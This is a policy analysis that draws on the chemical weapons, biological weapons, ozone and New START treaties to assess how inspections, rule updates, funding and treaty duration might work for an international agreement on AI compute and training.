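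No country has a veto in the OPCW's conference of member states. At a special session in June 2018, three months after the Salisbury poisoning, members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's staff identify attackers. In April 2020 the new investigation team reported reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the OPCW's secretariat had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. A year later the members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation.

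The accusation came three years after the attacks and did not lead inspectors to Syria's remaining weapons. Those were discovered only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government invited the inspectors in. As in Iraq, the main problem was an incomplete declaration. Syria had declared 26 sites, but the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports that more than 100 others may have been involved. In May 2026 inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of munitions that Assad had concealed, and the new government has handed over more than 100,000 documents, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

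The OPCW may be unable to pay for the rest of this work. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million was missing in late November. An independent expert told Reuters that the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million share by October (*Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, The Times of Israel, 2026). That would leave €13.6 million unpaid, about two-thirds of the shortfall. Dallafior told her staff that operations, including deployments to Syria, would pause in December. An AI inspectorate that relied on a leading AI power for a fifth of its income would face the same risk, and it might have to inspect the country that owed it money.

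### The Soviet programme and the protocol of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) relies on states to report on themselves. Since 1987 they have been expected to submit information each year on their laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. A state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could have vetoed an investigation.

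The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then built the largest biological weapons programme known. Wasil and colleagues report that Biopreparat, the organisation behind it, operated from 1973 to 1991, employed over 50,000 people and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, some of it for use in intercontinental missiles. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments had no right to inspect the site. Firm evidence came only when two senior scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

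Wasil and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of verification. That is probably right for a programme of this size, but inspectors with access might still not have proved a violation. An American and British team visited four of the institutes in January 1991 and left more suspicious, while their hosts continued to deny everything. Weapons work and vaccine work use much of the same equipment, and a small culture can grow into a large one within days, so a state need not keep a stock for inspectors to count. Monitoring AI raises similar problems because the same chips can be used for permitted and prohibited work, and model weights are easy to copy.

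In the 1990s the members began negotiating a protocol to add legally binding checks, including declarations by certain laboratories, visits to them, and investigations when a state raised a concern. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the draft would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The United States also feared that visits would expose the secrets of its drug companies and its defences against biological attack.

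These objections can both be true, even though one calls the inspections too weak and the other too intrusive. A visit to a declared vaccine plant could reveal a valuable production method and still miss an undeclared weapons laboratory. Supporters of the protocol could reply that even imperfect checks would be useful, because they would make a large programme like Biopreparat riskier to run.

Serious talks on verification did not resume until 2022, when BWC members set up a working group. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the draft report by the end of the group's August 2026 meeting. But the group decides by consensus, so any member can still block the whole text, and Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions. The United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures.

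Even full agreement on the draft would not create inspectors. The draft would set up another working group to discuss verification, and delegates were still arguing about what that group could discuss. The last session is due on 7–11 December 2026. The Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, who chaired the 2022 conference, was optimistic about a deal but warned that without one the whole process "risks imploding". The review conference that receives the report meets in 2027, and the next in 2032.

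### Letting measurements start the inspection

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, propose a way around the reluctance to accuse. Their short essay, published by Uppsala University, came out of a two-day research event in April 2026 and uses a database of 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used an international organisation's inspectors 47.4% of the time, and such organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did.

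From this the essay derives an AI inspectorate with three parts:

- A monitoring network would continuously collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with whatever readings companies volunteered.
- Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and others when the data looked odd or a state asked.
- An unusual pattern in computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, without any state having to accuse another.

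Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that the last part is necessary because states do not demand challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector. They leave open how to set the triggers and what access the inspectors would get. They also expect inspectors to be hard to recruit, because nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

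Automatic triggers for inspections would remove several of the obstacles in the Sudan case. No government would have to reveal its intelligence or risk its reputation on what the inspectors found. A visit would also be less of an insult if inspectors occasionally visited every member's data centres.

The database records what past treaties contained but not how well they performed, so it cannot show whether the triggers would work. A rough calculation shows that false alarms would be a problem. Suppose there are 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, the upper estimate given earlier, and the network checks each one weekly. If 1% of checks on compliant sites wrongly raised an alarm, there would be about 690 false alarms a year, nearly three times the OPCW's normal number of industry inspections, and an alarm from a site that was breaking the rules would be hard to pick out among them.

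Requiring two separate signals, such as unusual power use and an unexplained chip delivery, would reduce false alarms. If each had a 1% false alarm rate and they were independent, there would be only about seven false alarms a year. But if each signal caught 90% of violations, both together would catch only 81%, and the signals might not be independent, since an honest company that expands quickly will buy chips and use more power at the same time. Officials could instead decide which alarms deserve a visit, but governments would then put pressure on them, and the political problem would return. Governments would also bargain over the trigger levels beforehand, each hoping for levels its own sites would never reach.

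The triggers would also be least reliable at hidden sites, where challenge inspections are most needed. A hidden site would produce little data, unlike a declared data centre, and the only lead would often be a tip from an employee or another state's intelligence service. The right of states to demand an inspection, which the essay keeps, would therefore still matter.

Governments have rarely accepted automatic visits. The essay models its technical design on the monitoring network for the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. That network has 337 facilities and can detect an explosion without anyone first making an accusation. But the treaty is still not in force, and it allows an on-site inspection only if a member requests one and 30 of the 51 states on its council vote for it.

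The closest case of inspectors acting on their own measurements is the IAEA's in North Korea. In 1992 the agency's samples did not match the plutonium the country had declared. The following February the agency, which also had American satellite images, demanded access to two undeclared sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The mismatch had given the agency grounds to demand access, but the agency could not compel it. An AI treaty could make refusal a violation with a penalty agreed in advance, such as a halt to chip deliveries. That would put some pressure on a country that imports its chips, but much less on one that makes its own.

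## The ozone treaty: rules that can be updated and emissions measured independently

Members of the chemical weapons treaty first changed its list of chemicals 22 years after it came into force. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, have changed its rules far more often, and scientists can partly check compliance without entering factories. The protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. The original text, published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex (1988), required parties only to halve their use of the main CFCs. The parties have since tightened the limits repeatedly, and KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) puts the phase-out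 of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5%. The protocol has 198 parties, including every UN member.

### Adjustments and amendments

The parties can change the rules in two ways. An adjustment changes how much of a listed chemical they may make or use, and by when. It binds every party without ratification, including any that voted against it. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

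Under the treaty text reproduced by Japan's industry ministry, METI, all parties must receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. They try to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after the UN sends formal notice, according to the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

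At their London meeting in June 1990, the parties replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out of the main CFCs by 2000. The London adjustments took effect about eight months later, on 7 March 1991 (Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990)). Most of the adjustments of December 1995 also took eight months (United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996)). Including the advance notice, a new limit therefore takes at least 14 months, which is about half as long as the Novichok change took but still slow for AI.

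Amendments bind fewer states than adjustments do, because they bind only the parties that ratify them. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce HFCs. Ten years later 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, so 22 were still not bound. If an AI treaty copied this division, its members could lower a compute threshold by adjustment but would need an amendment to extend the treaty from training to research.

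The voting rule matters to large states. Under the 1987 rule, an adjustment needed a two-thirds majority that also represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the biggest users extra weight. According to the text published by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent office, the London Amendment replaced the consumption requirement with separate majorities among developing countries and among the other parties.

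No party has yet had to obey an adjustment it voted against. In July 2026 a dispute over a committee seat could have led to a vote, which the Ozone Secretariat said would be the first failure of consensus in the treaty's 40-year history. The adjustments are good evidence that states will agree to stricter limits without ratifying each one, but they do not show how a powerful state would react to a limit it had opposed.

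### Why states joined and stayed

The treaty requires parties to base adjustments on assessments by expert panels, which review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. The technology panel includes people from industry who know which substitutes work. Governments are therefore less likely to face a limit that their companies cannot meet, or to leave the treaty because they dispute the facts. The UN has created a scientific panel on AI, but no treaty requires governments to base limits on its findings.

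Funding brought in countries that had not caused most of the damage to the ozone layer. China and India joined only in 1991 and 1992, after richer countries had agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund. It pays the extra cost of changes such as converting a refrigerator factory to a different coolant. Developing countries also got more time to comply. A government that left the treaty would lose the money, and its companies would still have to sell to countries that were abandoning CFCs.

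The fund is now shrinking. The parties provided $965 million for 2024–2026. For 2027–2029, KT Press reports estimated needs of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, but at their November 2026 meeting in Kigali the parties agreed on $695 million, which covers 41% to 57% of the estimated need. allAfrica reports that $335 million of this is carried over from earlier. A similar fund could attract smaller states to an AI agreement, but it would have little influence on the United States or China, which would probably be expected to pay for it.

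A party that misses a target first goes before a committee of ten parties, which usually helps it draw up a plan to catch up. Penalties come later and can include suspending its rights under the treaty. In 1995 Russia said it could not meet the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties accepted a later schedule, linked it to foreign money for closing the plants, and restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals in the meantime. Russian production stopped in 2000. This approach makes it safer for a government to admit a failure and stay in the treaty. It suits CFCs because a few years' delay does limited damage, whereas a response to a forbidden training run might come after the developer had finished and copied the model.

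The treaty also bans trade in the listed chemicals with states outside it, unless they can show that they follow the same rules. Every new member therefore left outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers. Similar limits on HFC trade begin in 2033, which gives the 22 parties that haven't ratified the Kigali Amendment a reason to do so by then. The original ban had force from the start because the largest CFC producers were already members. A ban on selling AI chips to non-members would be much weaker if the United States or China did not join.

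### How scientists detected secret CFC-11 production

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. The treaty required all production for such uses to end by 2010, and parties had reported almost none since 2006. Old foam was still leaking the gas, but scientists expected those leaks to shrink. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) showed in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions had instead risen after 2012.

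They worked this out from measurements at remote stations, using in essence a simple sum:

emissions = amount destroyed in the atmosphere + change in the amount remaining

The atmosphere held about 5.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 in the mid-2010s. CFC-11 lasts 57.5 years on average, so about 94,000 tonnes broke down each year. The total fell by only about 25,000 tonnes a year, so roughly 69,000 tonnes must have entered the air annually. Montzka and colleagues' more careful estimate was 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014–2016, which was 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year (one standard deviation) more than in 2002–2012.

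Two other measurements supported the result. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50%, as it would if emissions in the north had increased. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels began to rise and fall each autumn together with those of other industrial gases arriving from eastern Asia.

Unreported production was more likely than the innocent explanations the researchers considered. Changes in high-altitude air circulation could account for at most half of the apparent increase. Demolished buildings release CFC-11 from old foam, but the share escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years to explain the measurements.

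The remote stations could not locate the source precisely. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from closer stations, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The stations measured the gas in passing pollution, and the researchers used weather data to calculate where the air had come from. The increase came mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and the area around them (Dialogue Earth, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*). Eastern China accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise.

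Journalists and campaigners provided evidence that air samples could not provide. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency had reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11. China's environment ministry disputed the findings about eastern China but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties (HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*). Chinese authorities also inspected factories and closed some illegal plants, but they found much less production than the atmospheric measurements implied.

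The emissions then fell quickly. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from the American agency that runs one of the two global measuring networks, gives these estimates in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (world figure to 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Changes in emissions are more certain than the world totals suggest, because much of the ±10 comes from uncertainty about the gas's lifetime, which affects every period similarly. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, put the one-year fall at 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes. According to NOAA, eastern China contributed 60 ± 30% of the decline from the 2014–2017 average.

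| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | The worldwide ban on production takes full effect |
| About 2013 | Emissions begin to rise |
| November 2017 | Montzka and colleagues submit their paper |
| May 2018 | The journal *Nature* publishes it |
| Late 2018 and 2019 | China carries out inspections |
| May 2019 | Rigby and colleagues identify eastern China as a major source |
| 2019 | Emissions return to about their 2008–2012 level |
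| February 2021 | Two studies report the decline |

Detection therefore took about five years, and identifying the main region took another year. The delay is understandable, since an extra 13,000 tonnes a year was only about 0.24% of the CFC-11 already in the air. Emissions fell within about a year of the finding becoming public. Montzka and colleagues think enforcement in China and elsewhere was the probable cause. But emissions from eastern China were already declining in 2018, possibly before the paper appeared, so publication may not explain the whole decline.

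The measurements also left the size of the violation unclear, because most of the new CFC-11 probably went into foam, which releases it over many years. Montzka and colleagues estimate that at the start of 2020, such products still held between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 from the unreported production.

### Where nobody is measuring

NOAA says nobody has identified the sources of the remaining emissions because global monitoring has gaps. The monitoring stations at Gosan and Hateruma happened to be downwind of Shandong and Hebei. A factory elsewhere might have added to the global total without anyone knowing which country it was in.

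The parties have been slow to fill these gaps. In 2024 the environmental group NRDC reported that several regions had no monitoring stations, and that the parties had set aside $400,000 for a first round of work on new sites. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/1* shows that they were still evaluating possible locations in November 2025. In July 2026, eight years after the CFC-11 discovery, they were discussing pilot sites, according to the research institute IISD.

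The gaps also matter for the newer rules on HFCs. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption peaked in 2023 and that almost all parties have met their first targets. But KT Press notes that reported emissions of one of these gases, HFC-23, disagree with estimates based on atmospheric measurements. Better measurements could help show whether some factories are underreporting or the methods for estimating their emissions are wrong.

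### What AI lacks, and what it could copy

The monitoring stations measured CFC-11, a gas that mixes through the whole atmosphere, so their total included emissions from factories that no government had declared. A training run releases nothing comparable. The nearest equivalent would be to subtract the number of chips at declared sites from the number made, but that would not show where the missing chips were.

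Slow detection was tolerable for ozone because the damage builds up gradually. Montzka and colleagues expect the unreported production to add less than 2.5% to the chlorine in the atmosphere if the lower emissions continue. An AI breakout could leave much less time to respond than the five years it took to notice this violation.

Substitutes made the ozone rules cheaper to obey. Chemical companies could replace the old coolants they sold with new ones, and some expected to profit from the change. Progress has been slower where substitutes are lacking. In July 2026 the parties were still discussing halon 1301, a fire-extinguishing chemical that civil aircraft still use. Smaller or specialised AI systems could replace a forbidden frontier model for some uses, but probably not for those for which its developer wanted greater general capability.

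CFCs also had few military uses that gave states a reason to resist the treaty. A state that gave them up while a rival cheated might lose some sales, but it would not expect to end up at a military disadvantage. Governments that see frontier AI as a source of military power would have much more to fear from a rival secretly violating an AI agreement.

Supporters of copying the adjustment procedure can reply that it does not depend on any of these advantages. It lets states change numbers without renegotiating the treaty, and a compute threshold will need frequent changes. States could also agree on a schedule of thresholds in advance, as the ozone parties did with their production limits, and use adjustments only when the schedule proved wrong. This would reduce the problem of the 14-month delay.

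The harder question is whether the United States and China would agree to let others outvote them. Weighting votes by compute, as the Montreal Protocol weighted them by consumption in 1987, would probably let the United States, but not China, block any change by itself. Requiring separate majorities in two groups, one led by each country, could give both a veto but lead to more deadlock. The notice period for leaving matters too. A party to the Montreal Protocol must give a year's notice, so it cannot escape an adjustment that takes effect in six months. With the four months' notice that Finke suggests for an AI agreement, a state could leave before a new limit applied to it.

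## New START and the record of how long agreements last

A state can escape a treaty without withdrawing from it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, let either country withdraw on three months' notice, and neither did. But when it expired on 5 February 2026, its inspectors had not visited a missile base for almost six years.

### How each side counted the other's warheads

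New START took effect in February 2011 and covered long-range nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, it allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, on at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side had four sources of information about the other:

- Twice a year, each declared its total number of deployed warheads and the number at each missile and submarine base.
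- Between declarations, each notified the other when a missile moved or changed status. Every missile had its own identifier, and Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk.
- Each could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons.
- Each used its national technical means, a state's own ways of watching others without their help, such as satellites. Both promised not to interfere with these or to hide weapons from them.

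The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* notes that national technical means supply most of the information, while inspections confirm what the other side has declared. Both countries used the system fully at first. By February 2018 they had exchanged more than 14,700 notifications, or about six a day, and carried out 252 inspections, according to the Arms Control Association. Those inspections were the full quota for two countries over seven years.

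The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how an inspection of deployed missiles worked. The hosts first declared how many warheads were on each missile at the base. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover to protect their design as long as the number remained clear. The hosts therefore had to commit to every number before they knew which one the inspectors would check. Under proposals to re-run parts of AI training, owners would likewise hand over hashes before inspectors choose which parts to repeat.

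Ten missiles a year was a small sample. Suppose a country had 500 deployed missiles and had secretly put one extra warhead on 50 of them, which would take it about 3% over the warhead limit. Ten random checks would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of the overloaded missiles. If it had overloaded only five missiles, the chance would be 10%. The inspections could therefore deter a large violation much better than a small one.

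The treaty also made its limit easier to check by simplifying what inspectors had to count. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20, because both countries normally kept bomber weapons in storage and inspectors would have found none on the aircraft. Warheads in storage did not count, which left both countries with warheads they could load onto missiles if the treaty ended.

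The earlier START I treaty was more demanding, with 28 short-notice inspections allowed a year and American monitors permanently stationed at Votkinsk. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* argues that New START's lower quota lost little, because Russia had fewer sites by then and each inspection collected more information.

### How verification ended before the treaty did

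The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. A joint commission was due to meet in Egypt in November 2022 to discuss restarting them, but Russia called off the meeting the day before. The treaty required a meeting within 45 days of the requested date. Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends New START* reports that Russia refused to reschedule because of American conduct over the war in Ukraine. In January 2023 the State Department said it could no longer certify Russian compliance.

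Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending New START. A week later, on 28 February, it formally notified the United States and stopped sending data and notifications. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, but withheld its own data from March and its notifications from June. It had only a week's warning of the suspension, whereas a withdrawal would have given it three months.

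The U.S. State Department's assessment of 2024 shows unusually clearly what a government can know after inspections stop. The department had "high confidence" that Russia had made no large-scale move above the treaty's limits. But it judged that Russia was probably close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. It said that resuming inspections and data exchanges would have helped but would not have removed all uncertainty. Russia said it was keeping to the limits.

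The assessment comes from one of the parties and relies partly on secret evidence, so outsiders can't check it. Still, it suggests that satellites and other intelligence could rule out a big violation but not a small one. Missing a small violation was tolerable because a few extra warheads hardly affect the balance between two arsenals of this size. The department concluded that Russia's violations did not threaten American security. An AI agreement would have less room for error if a single hidden training run could give one side a decisive lead.

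In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's main limits for another year. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that President Donald Trump called this a "good idea" but that his government never formally replied. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control had to include China, whose arsenal was growing rapidly. China refused to join disarmament talks "at this stage", arguing that the two larger nuclear powers had a responsibility to make cuts first.

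Americans disagree about whether the treaty was worth keeping. In a letter to Rubio, leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) accused Russia of exploiting the treaty's terms while the United States remained constrained. The arms control advocate Kimball (2026), in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, objected that Trump had tried and failed in 2020 to make progress with Russia depend on a three-way deal. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that Russia could load stored warheads faster if the limits lapsed. Russia's conduct was a good reason to distrust the treaty's verification, but it did not show that the United States would be safer without a limit on Russian warheads.

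After New START expired, Russia said it would respect its limits as long as the United States did. American officials met Russian and Chinese delegations in Geneva in February, according to SpaceWar, but no negotiations on new limits followed. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping signed a declaration in Shenzhen promising a dialogue on nuclear risks. The declaration set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A day later Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported.

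Some less demanding arrangements have survived. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* reports that the United States and Russia still carry out a range of Cold War measures to reduce nuclear risks. For example, they have agreed to warn each other of missile launches, and each runs a communication centre around the clock. These measures set no limits on weapons and need no inspectors, so a government gives up little by continuing them during a crisis. Incident warnings for AI may likewise be easier to keep going than limits on training, but they would restrain much less.

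### Three inspections or seven

Under New START, both governments accepted that a few warheads might go uncounted. In the 1963 test-ban talks, Moscow and Washington could not agree on how much uncertainty was acceptable. Moscow's offer of three inspections a year and Washington's demand for seven were both political judgements, and as Daley points out, no technical expert had produced either number.

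Science could not settle the matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose seismographs recorded 70 tremors a year that could have been either earthquakes or underground tests, and five were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random, they would have a 20% chance of visiting at least one test site with three inspections and a 42% chance with seven. With only one secret test, the chances would be 4% and 10%. Seven inspections are clearly better than three, but the calculation doesn't show whether 42% is enough. Inspectors would also have picked the most suspicious tremors, which would have raised the chances by an amount nobody knew.

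The number of inspections each government would accept depended on what it feared. An American president needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate, where opponents could point to any remaining doubt. Soviet leaders saw each extra inspection as another opportunity for spying. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so a compromise of five inspections might not have produced a ban on underground tests. They left those tests out of the treaty and continued to conduct them.

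Daley warns that better technology may not end such disputes over AI. Software that extracts more information from the same records would help inspectors detect violations, but it would also let them infer more about what the owner meant to keep private. The owner would then want to release less, and the remaining doubts would give opponents at home a reason to demand still more access. Better detection could therefore make agreement harder.

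A more encouraging nuclear example is from 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed their first limits on long-range missiles without any on-site inspection. By then, each could use satellites to count the other's missile silos without permission. Satellites helped because they replaced access to the sites rather than making that access more revealing. AI has no such replacement yet, since satellites can find large data centres but can't show what they compute.

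### When inspection helps an attacker

Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, try to explain why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons. Weapons are expensive, so two states could often both gain by building fewer. To trust such a deal, each needs to see enough of the other's forces to confirm that it is complying. But the same access may reveal where the other's weapons are, how well it protects them and what it lacks. If that would help a rival win a war, the inspected state will refuse. Arms control is possible only if some level of access can reassure one side without endangering the other, and Coe and Vaynman argue that often none exists.

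They test the argument on three cases: Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, competition among the great powers between the world wars, and the military rivalry of the Cold War. They calculate that these account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but there are only three. It is also hard to prove why a government refused, because a state that fears exposure and a state that wants to cheat will both say that inspectors are spies.

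New START is an example of inspection access that did little harm. Satellites had already located the silos, so an inspector who counted the warheads on a missile learned little that would help destroy it. Submarines at sea stayed hidden and could retaliate even if an attack destroyed every base that inspectors had visited. Data centres are more exposed because they cannot move and a government may have no hidden reserve of similar size. Inspectors could also learn how to sabotage a site, or steal model weights that would help their own side catch up.

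Daley notes that some nuclear agreements also depended partly on each side accepting that it could not escape the other's retaliation. An AI agreement would lack that basis if either side expected its lead to become permanent.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why this trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, so they compare technologies by how easily an observer can tell the two uses apart and by how closely the technology is integrated with the rest of a country's economy and armed forces. When the uses look alike, inspectors need more intrusive access to detect a violation, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement if the technology is closely integrated.

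A long-range missile is easy to recognise and has its own bases, so inspectors can check it without seeing much else. Centrifuges for enriching uranium are harder to check because the same machines can make reactor fuel or weapons material, but they are usually in dedicated plants that have little to do with the rest of the economy. AI chips are harder still, because the same chip can be used to answer customers' questions, train a forbidden model or plan a military operation, and one data centre may be used for all three.

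Vaynman and Volpe compared modern weapons technologies using a new data set and found strong support for their theory. The data rely on qualitative judgements about each technology, so other researchers might classify some of them differently. A technology's classification can also change. Sensors that reliably recognised training would make different uses of computing easier to tell apart. Keeping military computing in separate buildings would make commercial data centres less sensitive to inspect, but inspectors might never be allowed to enter the military buildings.

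### Are the famous treaties typical?

Discussions of AI agreements return to the same few treaties, mainly on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and the ozone layer. People remember these because they were important or successful, so they may give a misleading idea of what an average treaty achieves.

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) collected 224 studies that tried to measure the effects of treaties, then combined the results of the 82 with better methods. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to improve results.

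These findings count against an AI agreement that relies on promises and reporting, but they have limits. Researchers often measure a treaty's effect by comparing members with non-members. This is unreliable when the states that join already planned to comply, and impossible when nearly every state belongs, as with the ozone treaty. A two-party treaty such as New START gives researchers even less to compare. The result on enforcement could also be partly misleading, since states may accept penalties most readily in treaties they already expect to obey.

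The ozone treaty is an exception among environmental treaties, perhaps because it restricted trade with non-members and allowed for suspending a member's rights. New START had no outside enforcer, yet both countries met its limits by the February 2018 deadline, when Russia declared 1,444 deployed warheads and the United States 1,350. Each knew that if it exceeded the limit, the other could do the same. This kind of mutual restraint can replace formal penalties as long as both sides can respond in time.

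An AI agreement would probably also need an organisation to run it, and many organisations do not last. In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) found that over a third of the more than 500 intergovernmental bodies created since 1815 no longer existed. In a later paper, she found that the immediate cause was often a war, an economic crisis or another shock. The most vulnerable organisations were those that were new, had few members or lacked a strong central structure. An AI inspectorate run by the United States and China would be new and have only two members.

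Some organisations close because a successor takes over their work, as the United Nations did from the League of Nations, so a closure is not always a failure of cooperation. The total also combines young and old bodies, so it doesn't give the chance that a new one will survive for a particular time. Small differences in yearly risk have a large effect over decades. An inspectorate with a 1% chance of closing each year would have a 74% chance of lasting 30 years, compared with 40% if the yearly risk were 3%.

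An organisation can survive without doing its job. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined international economic organisations and classified about 52% as alive, 10% as dead and 38% as "zombies", which continued to operate but made little progress towards their goals. Gray links vitality to an organisation's ability to recruit good staff and to act with some independence from its members. Because the sample consisted of economic organisations, the percentages may not apply to arms inspectorates. The finding about staff is more worrying for AI, because an inspectorate would have to compete for staff with companies that pay several times as much.

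New START was in a similar condition for its last three years. It was legally in force, but its commission did not meet and the two countries exchanged none of the required data. A simple count of treaties in force in 2025 would have included it.

### Fixed terms, renewal and withdrawal

Anyone drafting a long-term agreement has to decide when it ends, whether it can be renewed and how a member may leave. The main treaties between the United States and Russia (earlier the Soviet Union) handled these questions differently.

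| Treaty | Planned length | Notice needed to withdraw | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in force 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in force 1988 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I, in force 1994 | 15 years | Six months | Expired in December 2009 |
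| Moscow Treaty, in force 2003 | Until the end of 2012 | Three months | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START, in force 2011 | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | Three months | Expired in February 2026 |

The two treaties of unlimited duration each lasted about 30 years, while START I and New START each lasted 15. Five treaties are too few to prove that unlimited terms work better, and governments may choose such terms only when they already feel confident. But the default matters, because a government has to withdraw from an unlimited treaty and take the blame for ending it, whereas New START lapsed on a fixed date without either government having to withdraw.

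A fixed term can make states more willing to sign an agreement, especially when they do not know how a technology will develop. It also forces them to reconsider rules that may be outdated. But they may not have a replacement ready when the term ends. Fourteen months passed between the end of START I and the start of New START, and in that period neither the United States nor Russia had a treaty right to inspect the other's missiles. In 2021 the two governments agreed to extend New START only two days before it would have expired. The treaty allowed no further extension, so they would have needed a new agreement in 2026, when they were barely cooperating.

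The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) combined the two approaches. It had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to continue it. In 1995 they made it permanent, and they still hold a review conference every five years. The treaty continues even if a review fails, so disagreement is less dangerous, but members are under less pressure to settle it. Five years would be too long to wait for changes to an AI agreement. An AI treaty could continue by default, with technical limits that expire every year or two unless the members renew them.

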